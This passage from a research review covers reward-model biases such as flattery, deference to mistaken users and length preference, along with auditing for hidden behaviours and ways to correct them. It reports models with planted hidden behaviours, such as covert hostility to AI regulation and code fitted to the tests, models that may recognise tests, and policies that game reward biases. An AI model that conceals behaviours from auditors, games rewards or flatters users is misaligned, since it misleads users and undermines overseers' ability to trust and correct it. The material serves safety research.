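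The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. The low rate on the hardest models matters because preference data, like those conversations, contain no text explaining what the raters like, and most of the success in the original auditing game came from finding such text.

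### Why good tools did not always help

In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues describe a second kind of test, which doesn't use an agent. They applied each tool to the models and asked an LLM judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's audits.

One reason is that the agent used these tools too little. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it used prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. This explains why handing the work to a second model made such a difference.

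Some tools also misled the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, but few of these models had any tendency to sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering the model towards honesty was worse, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

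Agents also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. For the model that wrote code to fit the tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

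Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Until then, someone should read a tool's raw output before concluding that the tool found nothing.

For someone looking for rater bias, the results for individual behaviours are more useful than the averages. The agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat, since it appears in most responses. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries. This is probably because deference shows only when the user gets something wrong, which had more chance to happen in Petri's longer conversations. An investigator who already suspects deference can skip the search and test for it with pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's view.

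Changing the tool can help much more than repeating the audit. On one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, auditors found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 using a tool that describes the model's activations in words. At the chat-only rate, ten more audits would all miss the behaviour about half the time.

### What a clean audit is worth

AuditBench's success rates give a rough idea of how reassuring an audit that finds nothing should be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such behaviours 22% of the time, as on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. If it finds them 87% of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest models, the chance falls to about 1.4%. An investigator auditing a real model doesn't know which detection rate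 applies.

The assumption about false alarms is generous too. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The agent could also make ten guesses, of which at most a few were right, and in a real audit someone has to check all ten. The agent only had to name the behaviour, whereas the teams in the auditing game had to explain its cause.

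Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most public attempt to draw an overall conclusion about current models. It argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour and has gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment of the finished models. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

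METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

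The review was not an audit; Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it. The review covered catastrophic harm, not flattery or padded answers. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the review will offer less assurance as models improve.

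Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An auditor is also a kind of rater. If developers train on an audit's results or use them to choose between checkpoints, they select for models that do well with that auditor. Auditors should therefore withhold some test cases from the people who train the model.

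## How to correct a biased reward and check the correction

Once tests or an audit have traced a behaviour to a bias in the reward, a developer can edit the reward model, subtract a penalty from its scores, build a different reward, or change who labels the data. Any of these can reduce the measured bias, but it is harder to find out whether the policy then does better work or just exploits another bias.

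### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected the five reward models they had tested without retraining them. A reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the activations of its last internal layer, and a final scoring layer turns these into the reward. To find the direction that represents length, the researchers took maths questions with both a concise and a padded correct solution. They averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a vector $p$. They then replaced the activations $h$ of every response with

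$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The term $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations lie along the length direction, and $\alpha=1$ removes that component. If the scoring layer is a weighted sum with weights $w$, as it usually is, the edit lowers the reward by $\alpha(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. For example, if $\alpha=1$, $w^{\top}p$ is 0.4, and $p^{\top}h$ is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one, the padded answer loses 1.2 points and the concise one loses 0.4. The padded answer's score therefore falls by 0.8 points relative to the concise one's.

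The edit reduced two opposite length biases, the old DeBERTa model's preference for padded solutions and the newer models' preference for short wrong ones. It also worked on RewardBench 2, which the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length on that benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected if the edit removes a penalty on length.

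The edit for hedging used pairs of answers that differed only in whether they included the hedging phrase from the tests. After the edit, each reward model preferred the direct version on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version on questions where it hadn't.

Removing too much can destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a reward model gave higher scores to higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha=1$, then dropped to 0.01 with $\alpha=1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, $\alpha=1$ cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, so a developer has to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model.

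The edits had little effect on general accuracy, as measured by RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit and didn't change with the hedging edit. But the formal test only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, and 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues couldn't use this method to reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A reward model can ignore padding and still judge correctness, because a padded answer can be right or wrong. But when the user is right, the correct answer also agrees with the user. The researchers conclude that agreement lies along the same direction in the activations as useful signals, so subtracting that direction removes some of both.

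Li and colleagues propose a correction that can handle more complicated relationships but requires retraining. While the reward model learns to predict raters' choices, a second network learns to predict, from the reward model's activations, how the two responses differ in the biased feature. Training penalises the reward model for activations that make this second prediction easier. They report that the method reduced length, formatting and sycophancy biases and improved results on general benchmarks. The developer has to label the feature in every training pair. If the label is only "agrees with the user", the method could also discard useful agreement, so the label should separate true claims from false ones.

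### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues make that separation explicit. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every response that agrees. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda^*=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty divides them by the same amount.

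In the invented case where agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.5 and $\beta$ is 2, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^2/e^1=e$. Its logarithm is 1, so the penalty is 0.5. Both kinds of response now score 0.5, and agreement stays at its starting rate of 20% instead of rising to 40%.

The penalty equals the score gap here only because the scores don't vary within each group. In the earlier case, corrections score 1, most agreeing responses score 0, and 1% of agreeing responses are so persuasive that they score 5. That case needs no penalty at $\beta=1$ but a penalty of 1.70 at $\beta=2$. A developer who raises the optimisation pressure must therefore recalculate the penalty.

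That case also shows a weakness of the penalty, which limits how often the model endorses a false belief but not how convincingly it does so. With the penalty, the trained model still agrees 20% of the time, and more than 99% of those agreeing responses are now the persuasive kind, up from 1%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

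The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model can endorse a claim through selective framing without saying that the user is right, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to do this. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

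### Rubrics with visible weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that lets developers read directly how much it favours agreement, which they can't do with a conventional reward model. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that the same language model produced with the constitution as guidance.

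To score sycophancy, the grader compares the response with new responses to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion. When Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

The researchers then changed the weight to a penalty, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set, and trained the models to imitate those responses. To measure the effect, they asked the models to rate the same text out of five, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and maths solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly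 because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

A developer can also rule out such weights in advance. A second version of the reward allowed only positive or zero weights for desirable behaviours and only negative or zero weights for undesirable ones. The results were similar. A sign constraint guarantees that the sycophancy item never adds to the reward, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty, because the weight can be zero. Sycophantic responses could still gain points from other items, such as one for warmth.

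Limiting what a reward can represent may protect against some biases, even without constraining signs. Gaebler and colleagues added increasing amounts of gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped, while those trained with rubric rewards hardly changed. The relevant rubric item records whether a model treats men and women differently but not which group benefits, so the reward had little capacity to learn the stereotype.

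These policies all learned by imitating responses from a fixed set rather than by reinforcement learning, so they had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the grading. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that policies may next exploit any behaviour missing from the rubric.

### Changing who labels what

Developers can also try to prevent the bias by changing how they collect labels. A reward model learns its preference for agreement from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, so these pairs need the most careful labelling, by raters who can look up the facts.

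Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts. If they are right, a developer could reduce the bias by sending each prompt to someone other than its author, though this would do little about misconceptions that most people share. A developer could also hide the user's opinion from the rater when the question makes sense without it.

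Another option is to replace human raters with written rules or AI raters, and Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports this. But the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic responses more often than people did, so a developer would have to test the new rater for the same bias before using it.

### A length penalty that caused overconfidence

A correction can achieve its immediate aim and still make the model worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a common correction for long-windedness. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. From each score they subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens $n$:

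$$\text{corrected score}=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}.$$

Four training runs used each value of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). At $\lambda=8$, a response 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale would turn an even split into a 94% preference for the shorter response.

| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
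| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held up. But on open questions, the model with the strongest penalty was right 41% of the time while stating an average confidence of 84%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. The penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, measured by how often the model dropped a correct answer when challenged.

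When a penalty reduces the reward for one favoured feature, optimisation shifts to others that the reward still favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue, for example, that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and that reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

That explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra overconfidence comes from the model being wrong more often. The researchers didn't check whether the policy's confident responses earned higher rewards, or whether the model had started refusing more questions. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The drop in accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy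 of 29% to 52%.

### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They compare the policies on true quality and on biased features that the correction doesn't target.

| Outcome | True quality | Other biased features |
|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | Rises | No change |
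| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No visible effect | Stays the same | No change |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was partly useful. For example, a reward that does not depend on length may stop rewarding the extra information in some longer answers.

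By this definition, any change in another biased feature is a side effect, even a welcome one. A length correction that also reduced flattery would be a "success with a side effect", so an investigator should report the direction of each change as well as the label. The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to LLM judges' preferences may affect sycophancy differently from one fitted to people's preferences.

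### Why a fixed test set cannot separate them

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses. But during training the reward model scores responses written by the policy, and these may combine features differently.

The proof by Lamparth and colleagues uses a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the starting model's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. With $\beta$ as the optimisation pressure, removing a weight $c$ on length changes the trained policy's average for another feature $\phi$ by

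$$\Delta_\phi=-\beta\,c\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\text{length},\phi).$$

Suppose the starting model's longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.3 when both features are measured in standard deviations. Removing a length weight of 0.5 at $\beta=2$ then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If length and confidence are unrelated in another starting model's responses, the same correction doesn't change confidence. The covariance depends on the starting model, so you can't measure it by scoring a fixed set of other responses.

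The researchers construct four starting models and use the same reward model and correction for each. The true quality of every test response is also the same, so the benchmark results are identical in all four cases. Training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, and leads to substitution in the third and overcorrection in the fourth. A benchmark with fixed responses therefore can't predict which of these outcomes will occur, even if it is larger or tests for more biases.

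Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but a policy trained with a KL penalty behaves as if $\beta$ had been doubled. The bias may then seem to shrink only because training has become weaker. Comparing the spread of scores before and after the correction would reveal this.

Whether a length correction appears to work can depend on how it is tested. A 2025 method from Huang and colleagues fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length, then subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 responses per prompt, before and after correction. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the models were choosing between responses to the same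 prompt, and there the average correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On maths problems, the accuracy of the responses chosen by one of the models, AllenAI-Llama-8B, fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues' projection did better. It reduced the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, an automatic judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices to the original's. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the corrected choices won only 46.2% of the time. Fein and Lamparth developed the projection method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They also didn't measure confidence or agreement in the chosen responses, so the four favourable results could involve substitution.

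Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting preference-based rewards and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction, though many of the corrections may well have succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new best-of-64 tests. In one of the other three, balancing the training data by length cut a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would get 50%. Another 12 works found that the trained policy or the selected responses improved, but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality. None measured the policy's confidence.

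### Checking a correction

The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward and examine the responses that result. A developer can do this as follows:

1. Choose the measurements before looking at any results. They should include length, stated confidence, agreement with false beliefs and correctness, plus any other bias already found in the reward model.
2. Optimise the same starting model against the original reward and against the corrected one, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run with identical settings.
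3. Take all the measurements on both sets of responses, and on the starting model's. Correctness should come from questions with known answers, or from a judge that doesn't share the reward's rubric or training data.
4. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats the original reward, the correction was too strong. If none does, it has probably removed something useful.

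Even when a correction targets length, the check should also measure agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts were not reliably linked to length. Still, a length penalty could favour endorsement because endorsements tend to be shorter.

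Developers need more than one test of correctness. In the length-penalty experiment, the damage appeared on open questions, so a developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have called the correction a success.

Running the check with best-of-N takes less compute than with reinforcement learning, because both rewards can score the same responses. With 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, a developer generates about 33,000 responses once. But best-of-N may miss a rare behaviour that training would make common over hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning can reveal such behaviour, but a developer needs several runs, because results can differ between runs by much more than the sampling error, which is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions. Lamparth and colleagues needed 12 runs of a small model to compare three penalties. Repeating that at the scale of a commercial model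 would be very expensive, and results from a smaller model may not carry over, since the outcome depends on the starting model.

Even a thorough check covers only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of no substitution at all. Their method also compares averages, which can hide a change that affects few people, such as the vulnerable users in Williams and Carroll's experiment, so developers should report the measurements separately for the users and topics where a mistake would do the most harm.
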